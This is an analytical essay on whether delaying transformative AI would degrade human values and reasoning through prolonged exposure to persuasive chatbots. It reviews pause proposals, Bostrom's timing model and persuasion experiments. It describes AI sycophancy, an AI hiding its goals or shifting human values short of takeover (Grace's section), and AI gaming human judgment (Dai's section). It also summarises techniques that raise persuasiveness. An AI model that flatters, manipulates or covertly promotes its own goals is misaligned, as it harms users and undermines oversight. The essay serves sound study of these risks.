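# How Years of Pre-Transformative AI Could Change Human Values and Collective Reasoning During a Delay

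## What a delay in AI would mean and what could change during it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some people who think about the long-term future disagree about whether humanity should deliberately delay it. They mostly argue about safety, and whether the extra time would let researchers learn to control such systems. But a delay could also change the people who live through it, because they would spend those years with pre-transformative AI, which is highly capable and widely used but has not yet caused a change on that scale. Examples include chatbots that persuade, software that ranks what people see in a feed, and assistants that take over part of their users' reasoning. The people who eventually build transformative AI might end up with worse values and judgment than they would otherwise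 have had, or with better ones.

The term "transformative AI" comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which used it from 2016 to explain its grants on AI. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser defines it as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the coming of farming or of industry, and adds that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. As LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry explains, the term refers to AI's effects on the world, though it is easy to mistake it for a level of intelligence. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" are the terms that refer to what a system can do.

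Longtermists think the effects of present actions on the very distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions. They care about the values of the people who design, fund, direct or govern the first transformative AI, because early choices may be very hard to reverse. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way this could happen. After transformative AI arrives, those who already hold resources gain more, and people increasingly defer to AI systems whose outlooks have become self-reinforcing. Coalitions then hand their resources to these systems, which trade with one another, and each system's outlook determines how its share of the future is spent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence without any such turning point. In this account,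 AI gradually replaces human work and thought until economies, states and cultures no longer need people, which removes the incentive to serve them. If that is right, some of the damage could come before anyone would call AI transformative.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI now proves major mathematical theorems and has more than a billion users, but it is still pre-transformative because the term is defined by social and economic change, and the main economic figures are still in line with past trends. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and the US economy by 2.3%. The forecast assumes a rise of nearly 41% in oil prices, and the Fund's economists think the AI boom is offsetting part of the damage. AI's effect may therefore not be small,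 but the growth figures show nothing like an industrial revolution yet.

The boundary is less clear than the short definition suggests. Holden Karnofsky's longer 2016 definition also counts AI that could, unaided, do everything human scientists do in developing another revolutionary technology. AI that does original mathematics is closer to meeting that test than one would guess from economic growth figures. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, distinguishes levels of transformation, from a single field to society as a whole. On such a scale, AI may already have transformed mathematics without transforming the world economy.

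A delay that began now would therefore involve much stronger AI systems than the early debate considered. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) raised concerns about polarising feeds and false text from GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. It treated persuasion tools tailored to individual users as a possible later development. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues, describes language models as selecting people's information, often in place of a search engine, and giving them personal advice. It cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles.

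### Kinds of delay, and how long they last

A delay here means any deliberate postponement of transformative AI, from months to decades, while existing AI stays in use. Nobody in this debate proposes to switch off the chatbots, and what people live with during the delay depends on exactly what stops.

Under a training freeze, companies stop making more powerful models but keep selling the ones they have. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked for a six-month freeze in 2023. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a broader pause that covers AI research and development and starts as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. During a freeze, use of the existing models would still grow as companies built more products on them and people who had held out began using them.

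Under a general slowdown, new models keep arriving, but less quickly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for this in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that "an extra year or two" would now be worth a lot. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories asked the leading laboratories for a jointly negotiated and independently verifiable slowdown. A slowdown would give the public more time with each generation of AI, including the strong models just short of transformative.

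A late pause comes after a system is built but before it is fully deployed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes such a pause in his model of when to launch superintelligence. The public would keep using older models while a small group inside the laboratories worked with the new one, so the strongest influence would be on the builders.

Amodei's plan of November 2026 includes a waiting period that resembles a late pause but is narrower. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. As worded, the rule does not stop the company from selling the model to the public in the meantime, though the plan would let the government block a release it judged too dangerous. Anthropic has started with 14 days for its own models, a period that could grow, according to The Straits Times'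 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

These waits can delay AI milestones by more or less than their own length, depending on the milestone. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Using the same group's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumptions of one model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses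 that the range of possible outcomes is wide.

At the other end, Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take "many years" of slowdown. The restraint proposed in the letter from New York would last until safety has overtaken capability, which could take three years or thirty. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The longer the delay, the more time people spend using AI before it becomes transformative. People have had ChatGPT since November 2022, so an extra 126 days would add less than a tenth to the time they have already spent with such chatbots. That seems too short for a society's values to change much. A twenty-year pause could change them more, because a child who was five at its start would be twenty-five at its end, with no memory of school before chatbots, and might be working in a laboratory. In each case,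 the comparison is with how the same people would have changed without a delay. They would still have used AI, but for less time before transformative AI began to change their lives in different ways.

### Beliefs, values and the capacity to deliberate

Three things could change over such a period, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Factual beliefs, such as whether a vaccine is safe or how likely an AI system is to deceive its makers, are the simplest, and new evidence can correct them. Values are what people care about for its own sake and how they judge right and wrong. They differ from opinions on policies. Two people who share a concern for the poor may disagree about a minimum wage because they expect it to have different effects. If a chatbot changes one person's mind, it may have changed a belief about economics without changing that person's concern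 for the poor. A study that finds a change in policy opinions therefore does not by itself show a change in values.

Deliberating means weighing reasons, noticing what one does not know and changing one's mind for good reasons. People can become worse at this even if none of their particular beliefs change. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on the second of these abilities, with 3,132 participants. People answered hard questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong, and could always decline to answer. With that advice available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalising mistakes restored only some of the caution. Much of the loss of accuracy comes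 from the design, since the advice was always wrong. It is more telling that people almost stopped declining although doing so carried no penalty, even when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it.

Societies also have this capacity, called collective epistemics, which is how well a society forms accurate beliefs, corrects its errors and reasons together. It depends on individuals, newspapers, courts, universities and the habit of arguing with people who disagree. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers a path on which AI changes collective epistemics first. On that path, AI becomes embedded in how people find information and coordinate, and society already thinks differently, for better or worse, by the time it faces the harder problems of advanced AI.

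### What would count as worse

Opinions can change for the better during a delay, so it would be a mistake to measure decline by how much future opinions differ from present ones. An eighteenth-century defender of slavery who used this method would have recorded abolition as a loss. Today's opinions surely contain errors too, and if a delay led people to drop them, that would count in its favour.

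A better standard is based on how people arrive at their views. Its four parts are accuracy, independent judgment, the range of views people consider, and their willingness to correct errors. Accuracy applies directly to factual beliefs, but it applies to values only through the facts they depend on, such as whether a given animal can feel pain. The other three apply to both.

Independence has to be defined carefully. As Marchal and colleagues note, no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so people sensibly depend on scientists and journalists. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the worrying case, in which a person endorses a claim primarily because an AI endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the AI keeps affirming it. The paper separates this from assisted belief formation, where the system supplies reasons and comparisons and the person engages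 with them. Two users might leave a conversation with the same opinion even though only one of them engaged with the reasons for it.

*Technohybridism* (2026) argues that if AI narrows the range of phrases and concepts people use to express their thoughts, something is lost even when every sentence is true, because people have fewer standpoints from which to criticise an accepted view.

The standard is not neutral, since a person who values steadfast faith over open inquiry could coherently reject it. Its parts can also conflict. If everyone came to defer to one highly reliable assistant, accuracy would rise but independence and range would fall, and few people would be able to notice when the assistant got a rare question wrong. Whether that society would be worse off depends on how much those rare questions matter. For longtermists they may matter enormously, because they could include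 choices about what to use transformative AI for.

### How AI could cause a decline

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the concern. The large group that wrote it includes several researchers who run experiments on AI persuasion. The paper lists three mechanisms.

The first is persuasion and manipulation. Some of it is deliberate, as when a political campaign or an extremist group uses a chatbot to influence people, and some is a by-product of how companies build their systems. One example of such a by-product is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

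Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do thinking that people would otherwise do themselves. People have always done this, first with written lists and later with calculators. Yang and colleagues argue that AI makes a qualitatively different kind of offloading possible. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can summarize, evaluate and plan for people, which can take away the practice that maintains those skills.

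People and models influence each other through feedback loops, and so do models and other models. People write with the help of AI, developers train new models on that writing, and those models help with the next round of writing. Each round can narrow the range of ideas. Yang and colleagues believe this convergence, called homogenisation, has already begun. A strict training freeze would cut the half of the loop that passes through new training runs, while a long slowdown would allow more rounds before transformative AI arrived.

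The mechanisms may also reinforce one another. An assistant can presumably persuade people more easily once they have stopped checking its reasoning, and what those people then write can end up in the next model's training data.

Yang and colleagues warn that AI could harm collective reasoning, but they do not predict that it will. They think AI could also be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they add that this will not happen by default. Forethought describes tools that might help, such as software that flags misleading claims wherever they appear online or shows how often a public figure has been right.

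### Reading effect sizes and experiments

To compare studies that use different questions and scales, researchers often express their results in standard deviations (SD). One SD is the typical spread of answers in a population. The effect is the difference between the average of the group that used the AI and the average of the group that did not, divided by that spread:

effect in SD = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ SD

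If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, a shift of 5 points is an effect of 0.2 SD. If the answers are normally distributed, that would move a person from the median to about the 58th percentile. Most people would not notice this change in themselves, but it can still affect how many people hold strong views. If 10% of a population hold a view strongly enough to act on it, moving everyone by 0.2 SD raises that share to about 14%. The effect is measured at a single moment, so it doesn't show whether the change lasts or whether repeated exposures add up.

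Randomisation lets a researcher say that AI caused a difference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, with cognitive offloading as the statistical link. That pattern would appear if AI use weakened thinking, but also if people who already disliked hard thinking used AI more often, or if something else, such as age or education, affected both. When a researcher randomly assigns people to use AI or not, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later gap beyond what chance would produce comes from the assignment.

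Even a well-run randomised study can miss changes in how a whole society thinks over a delay of years. It compares people within one society at one time, and those in the group without AI still read what AI users write and share classrooms and offices with them. If the whole society's thinking changes, both groups change with it, and the difference between them can stay near zero.

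## The argument that a delay would worsen people's values, and the replies

The argument has six premises. Its parts come from writers who were mostly worried about AI persuasion in general, and at least one of them wants a very long pause.

1. Weaker AI stays in wide use during the delay. Records of how people use chatbots bear on this premise, which is nearly certain.
2. Living with that AI changes people's values or judgment. Short experiments test whether a conversation can change an opinion or a moral judgment. Field experiments follow people who use chatbots, AI companions or social media feeds for weeks, and other studies examine what happens to thinking and learning.
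3. The change is for the worse on balance. Trials of AI that corrects false beliefs or helps groups deliberate could show benefits that outweigh the harm.
4. The change reaches the builders. Experiments on the general public cannot settle this, so it needs separate evidence about the people who build and govern advanced AI.
5. The change lasts until the builders act. Follow-up surveys cover weeks or months, and only mathematical models reach the years beyond.
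6. The builders end up worse than they would have been without the delay. No experiment can compare two futures, so people have to infer this from everything else.

If all six are true, a delay makes the builders' values or judgment worse. Someone could accept that and still favour a delay, because the delay might make the AI itself safer by enough to compensate.

### Where the worry comes from

Daniel Kokotajlo set out an early version of this argument in *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 Center on Long-Term Risk essay that he labelled as speculation. Persuading people does not require general intelligence, so persuasion tools could become powerful before AI can do everything humans do. Kokotajlo had in mind feeds, chatbots and software that tests which messages work on which audience. He also imagined "coaches" that read a person's past conversations and advise someone else on how to win that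 person over. Such tools can learn constantly from millions of conversations, while earlier propagandists had to rely on slow, unreliable feedback.

Small improvements could matter because ideas spread from person to person. If a tool makes an idea spread 10% faster at every round of retelling, the tenth round reaches about 2.6 times as many people as it otherwise would. Still, Kokotajlo expected collective reasoning to get worse only moderately, because the tools and people's defences would both improve gradually. He thought it possible but unlikely that truth would win if every side had good argument-making software, since twenty years of internet use had not had that effect.

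Kokotajlo also argued that the time that matters is the time left until nobody can reduce the risk from AI, a point that may come well before any disaster. A society that has become worse at noticing and solving problems has less useful time before then. By this reasoning, a ten-year delay adds less than ten years of useful time if the people using it are getting worse at those tasks. He added that a decline among the people working on AI risk, or among those they hope to influence, would be almost as bad as a general one.

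Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the same danger in 2021 and was more doubtful about quick persuasion. She did not expect short conversations with an untrusted machine to change much, because people who were easily talked into harmful actions by strangers would have fared badly in human evolution. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, but mainly by spending time with them, and an AI companion has unlimited time. Barnes thought that after some months it might affect a person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would.

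She expected such products to take several years to spread and have an effect, so they would matter only if AI developed fairly slowly. A delay would give them that time. Companies could produce this result unintentionally, because training a system on its users' approval tends to make it sycophantic.

Barnes worried most about a world that has solved alignment in the narrow sense that AI does what its users intend. In that world, people might still lack what she called philosophical competence, and persuasive systems could then distort how people reflect on their own values. She guessed that the persuasion problem was perhaps a tenth as large as the standard risk of misaligned AI. She also thought most past alarms about declining public reasoning had been wrong, which is a reason to demand good evidence for this one.

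Katja Grace, in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, points out that an AI system with unusual goals of its own could promote them long before it could seize power. If it talks to billions of people, it could argue for its goals or quietly take them for granted. Writers on AI risk often imagine such a system hiding its goals until it can take over, but a small, likely influence on human values may serve those goals better than a slim chance of controlling everything. In the worst case, people could lose most of what they care about while AI was still far too weak to take over.

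Grace does not think this is obviously bad. If an AI gradually changed the symbols people use to communicate, and people still enjoyed their conversations, both the people and the AI might gain. She also limits the claim to surface values, such as tastes and customs, and leaves open whether deeper values change. The argument against a delay requires deeper values to change, because a builder with new tastes but the same moral concerns would probably make the same decisions.

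### Bostrom's model of the cost of waiting

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes this worry in a calculation about delay. It compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful launch might cure most of what kills them, so during a delay people would die who might have been saved.

In the simplest version that allows for delay, people today face a yearly risk of death m₀ of 1 in 40. A successful launch lowers it to m₁, which is 1 in 1,400. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after this many years:

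t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. If the initial risk is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 9.4 years.

A fuller version adds a late pause, between building the system and deploying it. Researchers can then study the real system, so safety improves quickly at first and more slowly later. The best length for this pause is often months or a few years. Systems close to general intelligence could create dangers during the pause, which make waiting riskier. The dangers listed are "epistemic corrosion", bioweapons, autonomous weapons and rising tension between states.

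To see how much such dangers matter, Bostrom doubles the death rate from the moment the system exists. In his fuller model, this shortens the best pauses only modestly, because the biggest safety gains come early and are worth waiting for even in a dangerous world. In his simplest formula, the same doubling cuts the wait from 9.4 years to 4.3.

In the model, worse values and reasoning therefore matter only if they kill people. If everyone lived as long as before but had worse values or reasoned badly, the best pause would be the same. Bostrom also calculates only for people already alive and leaves future generations to later work, but longtermists worry about value change mainly because of those generations. So the modest effect of doubling mortality is not evidence that value change would have a modest effect.

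Worse judgment could also slow safety research, which the formula can represent through r. If it cut progress from 10% a year to 2%, launching immediately would be the best choice under the formula, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone, because waiting would improve safety too little. Someone who counts future generations would have good reason to reject that conclusion. Bostrom also notes that safety tests help little unless decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, and that too depends on the builders' judgment.

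Bostrom lists longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI as one way a pause could backfire. Another is a recession that leads people to see the world as a fight over limited resources, with more conflict and tribalism. Such a recession could worsen people's values even if chatbots didn't persuade anyone.

### Comparing a delay with no delay

Going ahead without a delay would not protect people from AI persuasion. They would meet stronger systems sooner, with less practice and fewer safeguards. A delay postpones that meeting and puts extra years with weaker systems before it. The right comparison is between these two exposures, and can be written as a sum:

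effect of a delay = effect of the extra years with weaker AI + (effect of stronger AI on people who had those years − effect of stronger AI on people who did not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra years lower people's judgment by 0.1 SD, and that stronger AI would later lower it by 0.4 SD in people without the extra practice but by 0.2 SD in people with it. The delay then leaves people 0.1 SD better off, because they lose 0.3 SD in total instead of 0.4 SD. If the extra years taught them nothing useful, the delay would leave them 0.1 SD worse off, and worse still if years of relying on chatbots had made them easier to persuade. A finding that today's AI harms judgment therefore doesn't settle whether a delay would leave people worse off overall.

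It is unclear how well practice would protect people. Kokotajlo accepts that people have learned to recognize older forms of propaganda, but thinks new tools may improve faster than people can adapt. Someone who has learned to discount a flattering chatbot might still be unable to resist a much more persuasive one.

The effect on people's values depends on the kind of delay. A training freeze gives people no practice with stronger models, and Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during it. AI might then improve suddenly when the freeze ended, and people would have had no chance to adapt gradually.

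A delay also gives people time to build better tools for reasoning. Barnes thought the order of events could be decisive. If most people already use truthful assistants when powerful persuasive systems arrive, those assistants can filter out much of the manipulation. If the persuasive systems spread first, whoever controls them can distort later efforts at truthfulness to serve their own interests. But advertisers and governments can use the same years, and they have more money. Barnes put spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020, and guessed that states spend tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda.

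The best defense of the original argument is that, without a delay, values might not have time to change. If AI went from its present state to transformative within a year, its builders would make their first big choices with much the same values they have today. They would face stronger persuasion, but it would have little time to change their values.

How well a fast transition protects present values depends on when people make the choices that are hard to reverse. If the builders make them at launch, a fast transition protects those values. If societies make them over the following decades, people will face the strongest persuaders throughout, and how well prepared they were at the start will matter more.

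### Whether human values should be the benchmark

Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual longtermist case for delay, questions whether human values deserve this protection. That case treats human extinction through AI like extinction from an asteroid strike. Barnett replies that an asteroid would leave no civilisation behind, while AI systems that replaced humanity could build their own. If those systems were conscious and could flourish, a strict utilitarian would have no reason to prefer humans simply because they are human. He concludes that the usual case depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

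One commenter objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would have comparable value. Barnett replied that there is no good evidence for the opposite view either, so people should suspend judgment. Another commenter argued that AI systems would probably not care about the things humans care about, which would make the future worse by human standards. Barnett asked whose standards those were. He said that his own values differ from those of most living people, and that present values differ from those of later generations.

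That last point does little to weaken a standard based on how people form their views, because such a standard does not depend on any one generation's opinions. People would also need to reason well to judge Barnett's own question, since it involves hard problems about consciousness and moral worth. His view does affect how much a decline in the builders' values would matter. It would matter less if an AI civilisation could be good whatever its makers valued. But if the builders' choices largely determine what AI systems value and whether they flourish, the decline would matter just as much to an impartial utilitarian as to anyone else.

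### Dai and MacAskill on how long to pause

The computer engineer Wei Dai has warned about AI persuasion for years, and Kokotajlo's essay opens with two of Dai's remarks about it. Dai nevertheless wants AI development to stop for a long time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, Dai says that probably nobody can reduce some AI risks, including persuasion, to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. Defending against persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which asks what makes philosophical reasoning good and how anyone can tell. Dai expects that to take decades, as work in comparable fields has.

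The philosopher William MacAskill replied that short pauses bring most of the benefit. He supports slowing the stage in which AI rapidly improves its own software, and favours a pause when AI reaches roughly human level. He assumed that the value of extra time grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same value, so stretching that stage from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

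Dai answered that long pauses look better if several problems must all be solved. Dai's example is a problem whose chance of being solved after x units of time is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If x is in years, the chance is 50% at the start, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four such independent problems, the chance of solving all of them is 6% at the start, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Dai also hopes that a long pause would allow time to enhance human intelligence, and that humanity might eventually reason well enough to make a sound decision about AI.

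Neither curve allows for a decline in people's judgment during the pause. Suppose a pause of T years has a benefit of k ln(T), and declining judgment reduces it by a fixed amount c each year. The net benefit is then k ln(T) − cT, which is highest when T = k/c, and delay beyond that point does more harm than good. Such a decline would barely affect the case for a pause of months, but it could defeat the case for one of decades. Dai's position therefore depends much more than MacAskill's on people's judgment not declining, or on enhancement making up for the loss.

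### Pausing now or later

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai was surprised that MacAskill preferred a later pause, because people could use a pause now to work on metaphilosophy and to get AI companies to take moral uncertainty seriously. The first human-level AI systems might then be competent and critical moral advisers. Without that work, they might give bad or flattering advice.

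Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, tentatively preferred an international pause in two years to one now. He thought the later pause could plausibly do ten times as much good, because AI would be able to help with the problems by then. He also thought that a pause soon after the release of GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing, and that people's willingness to pause is limited and should not be used up too early.

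Dai saw no reason to assume there could be only one pause, since an early one might create the institutions and precedent for another. Dai also doubted that later systems would help with philosophy. Developers can train AI most easily in fields such as mathematics and coding, where feedback is quick and easy to get, but philosophy offers no such feedback. Systems might become better at convincing people of bad ideas than at finding good ones. Davidson agreed that AI that could not do philosophy properly would not speed it up, but thought that systems had been fairly good at it so far. He added that philosophy needs only thinking, while scientists often have to wait for experiments.

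These proposals would expose the public to different AI systems. A freeze now would keep people using today's models, which tend to flatter them. A pause two years later would leave people with much stronger systems, which could be better tutors or better manipulators. Evidence about today's chatbots is more relevant to a freeze now than to a later pause.

### Handing philosophy to AI

MacAskill also suggested preparing AI to work on these problems months earlier than it otherwise would, and making sure important decision-makers listen to the results. Dai replied that human judgment is currently the only way to tell whether such work is making progress, and that it may be easier for AI to game that judgment than to make real progress. Leaders might also have good reasons not to trust the answers.

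Dai describes the difficulty as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, objections and replies. If every argument drew three replies, ten rounds would produce about 59,000 branches. People who have read the same part of the tree already reach different conclusions. AI could expand the tree until no human had time to read it, and many people would then be tempted to accept the AI's conclusions. Dai calls this "enormously risky" even with AI that accepts human correction.

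Another participant guessed at several positions MacAskill might hold and asked him to choose between them. One was that AI might corrupt human values even if it does what people intend, and that a sane world would pause for decades. Since no such pause is coming, people should improve AI's philosophical ability instead. Another was that well-aligned AI would not corrupt values, and that giving everyone a share of the future and letting them trade would lead to a good result. A third was that corruption would not matter much because AI, not ordinary people, should make the biggest decisions.

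Handing the decisions to AI would weaken the argument against a delay, because the builders' values would then matter less. But people would still have to choose which systems to trust and judge whether those systems were ready. Dai also pointed out that different systems could give different people very different answers, and wondered what xAI's chatbot Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy.

Time alone may not improve anyone's values, with or without AI. Dai thinks morality is largely a competition for status, and that people rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their status. If that is right, a society could spend a twenty-year pause changing its moral views for reasons that have little to do with whether the new views are correct.

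### Which premise carries the most weight

The argument is valid only if "values or judgment" means the same thing throughout, so each kind of change has to satisfy every premise by itself. For example, evidence that a chatbot changes opinions about taxes cannot be combined with evidence that students who use AI write worse essays.

Suppose weaker AI does lasting damage to the builders' judgment during a delay. The delay could still be better for them than no delay, because stronger AI might have done more damage. The argument therefore depends on the premise that a delay would do more damage than no delay. This premise is almost the same as the conclusion, so the other premises serve mainly as reasons to believe it. It is also the hardest premise to test by experiment.

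The next most important premise is that the change in values reaches the people building AI. They are a small and unusual group, and many of them know how these systems work. That might protect them, or they might use AI so heavily that their values change sooner than anyone else's. If they were unaffected, a large effect on the general public would matter less, although voters and customers would still put pressure on them. An effect that was small on average would still be worrying if it were concentrated in a few AI laboratories.

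The argument is strongest against a long training freeze, if the alternative is a fast transition in which the builders make irreversible choices almost at once. During the freeze, people would spend decades with flattering chatbots and get no practice with anything stronger, whereas without it they could decide with the values they have now. The argument is much weaker against a slowdown of a few months, which adds little exposure and gives people slightly longer to get used to each new system.

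## Short experiments on changing opinions and moral judgments

Most research on AI persuasion uses survey experiments. Typically, paid participants rate how far they agree with a statement, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate it again. This is the most direct test of whether AI can change what people think, which is part of the second premise of the argument against a delay. The evidence is strong on political opinions but much weaker on moral judgments.

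### Political opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, using 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards the researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

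On a 100-point scale, the average conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. If the SD were 25 points, as in the earlier example, that would be a little under 0.4 SD. This is a large effect for a nine-minute conversation about politics.

Conversation also worked better than a single message. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model added about 3 more. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two American studies that neither interaction nor tailoring the message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British result doesn't prove that the back-and-forth itself made the difference, because a conversation also takes longer than a short message and has room for more arguments.

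When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or roughly three or four points.

The study also compared larger models, post-training and prompting as ways of making a model more persuasive. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Changing the prompt, meaning the instructions the model receives before the conversation, raised it by as much as 27%.

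| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The small gain from personal information is surprising because much public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to each voter. The reply-picking software deserves more attention. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring reply at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o,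 a far larger and more expensive model.

A training freeze that stopped companies from building larger models would not stop a campaign group from making an existing one more persuasive. Models could keep getting more persuasive throughout a long freeze unless it also covered cheap post-training, which would be hard to police on models that people have already downloaded.

### Facts, falsehoods and information density

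Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuade mainly by supplying information. They measured information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Instructions to use facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest changes of opinion. Across the eight sets of instructions they tested, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Telling the models to link an issue to the listener's moral values, a technique called moral reframing, changed opinions less than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible.

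The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, so the instructions caused the differences in persuasion. They did not assign the number of claims separately. Instructions to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or how expert it seems, and either could account for some of the persuasion. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was high, at 0.77, but its uncertainty range was 0.09 to 0.99.

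If the opinion changes in these experiments come mainly from new facts, the experiments are weaker evidence of changes in values than the size of the effects suggests, because new facts can change people's opinions of a policy without changing their values.

Some of the beliefs people acquire this way are false. The researchers used another AI model, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims and found 81% of them accurate. Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In those conversations the chatbot made about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate.

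The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that produces many supporting facts may run out of true ones. If so, developers could make chatbots more accurate without making them much less persuasive.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that more information always persuades better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two American experiments with 19,145 participants on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They compared Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt with a plain instruction to persuade. In the second experiment, the information prompt changed the share of people taking the chatbot's side as follows.

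| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The loss for GPT is more convincing because an older model, GPT-4.1, also showed a clear loss in the first experiment.

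Chen and colleagues then had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Use of sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a representative, had the strongest positive relationship, but they may not have caused the change, since a chatbot may make them mostly to people it is already persuading. The results suggest that information density explains the persuasiveness of some models well and others poorly, so findings about one generation of chatbots may not apply to those that people would use ten years into a delay.

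The first of these experiments also compared chatbots with a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and the video by 13.5. But the chatbots had several minutes of each person's attention, which few campaigns get from a voter.

### Votes and petitions

Opinions of presidential candidates may be harder to change than opinions on a policy that someone has barely thought about, because most voters already have a view of the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, a Canadian or a Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect lasted for more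 than a month. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that in a further experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the model moved sceptics by nearly 15 points.

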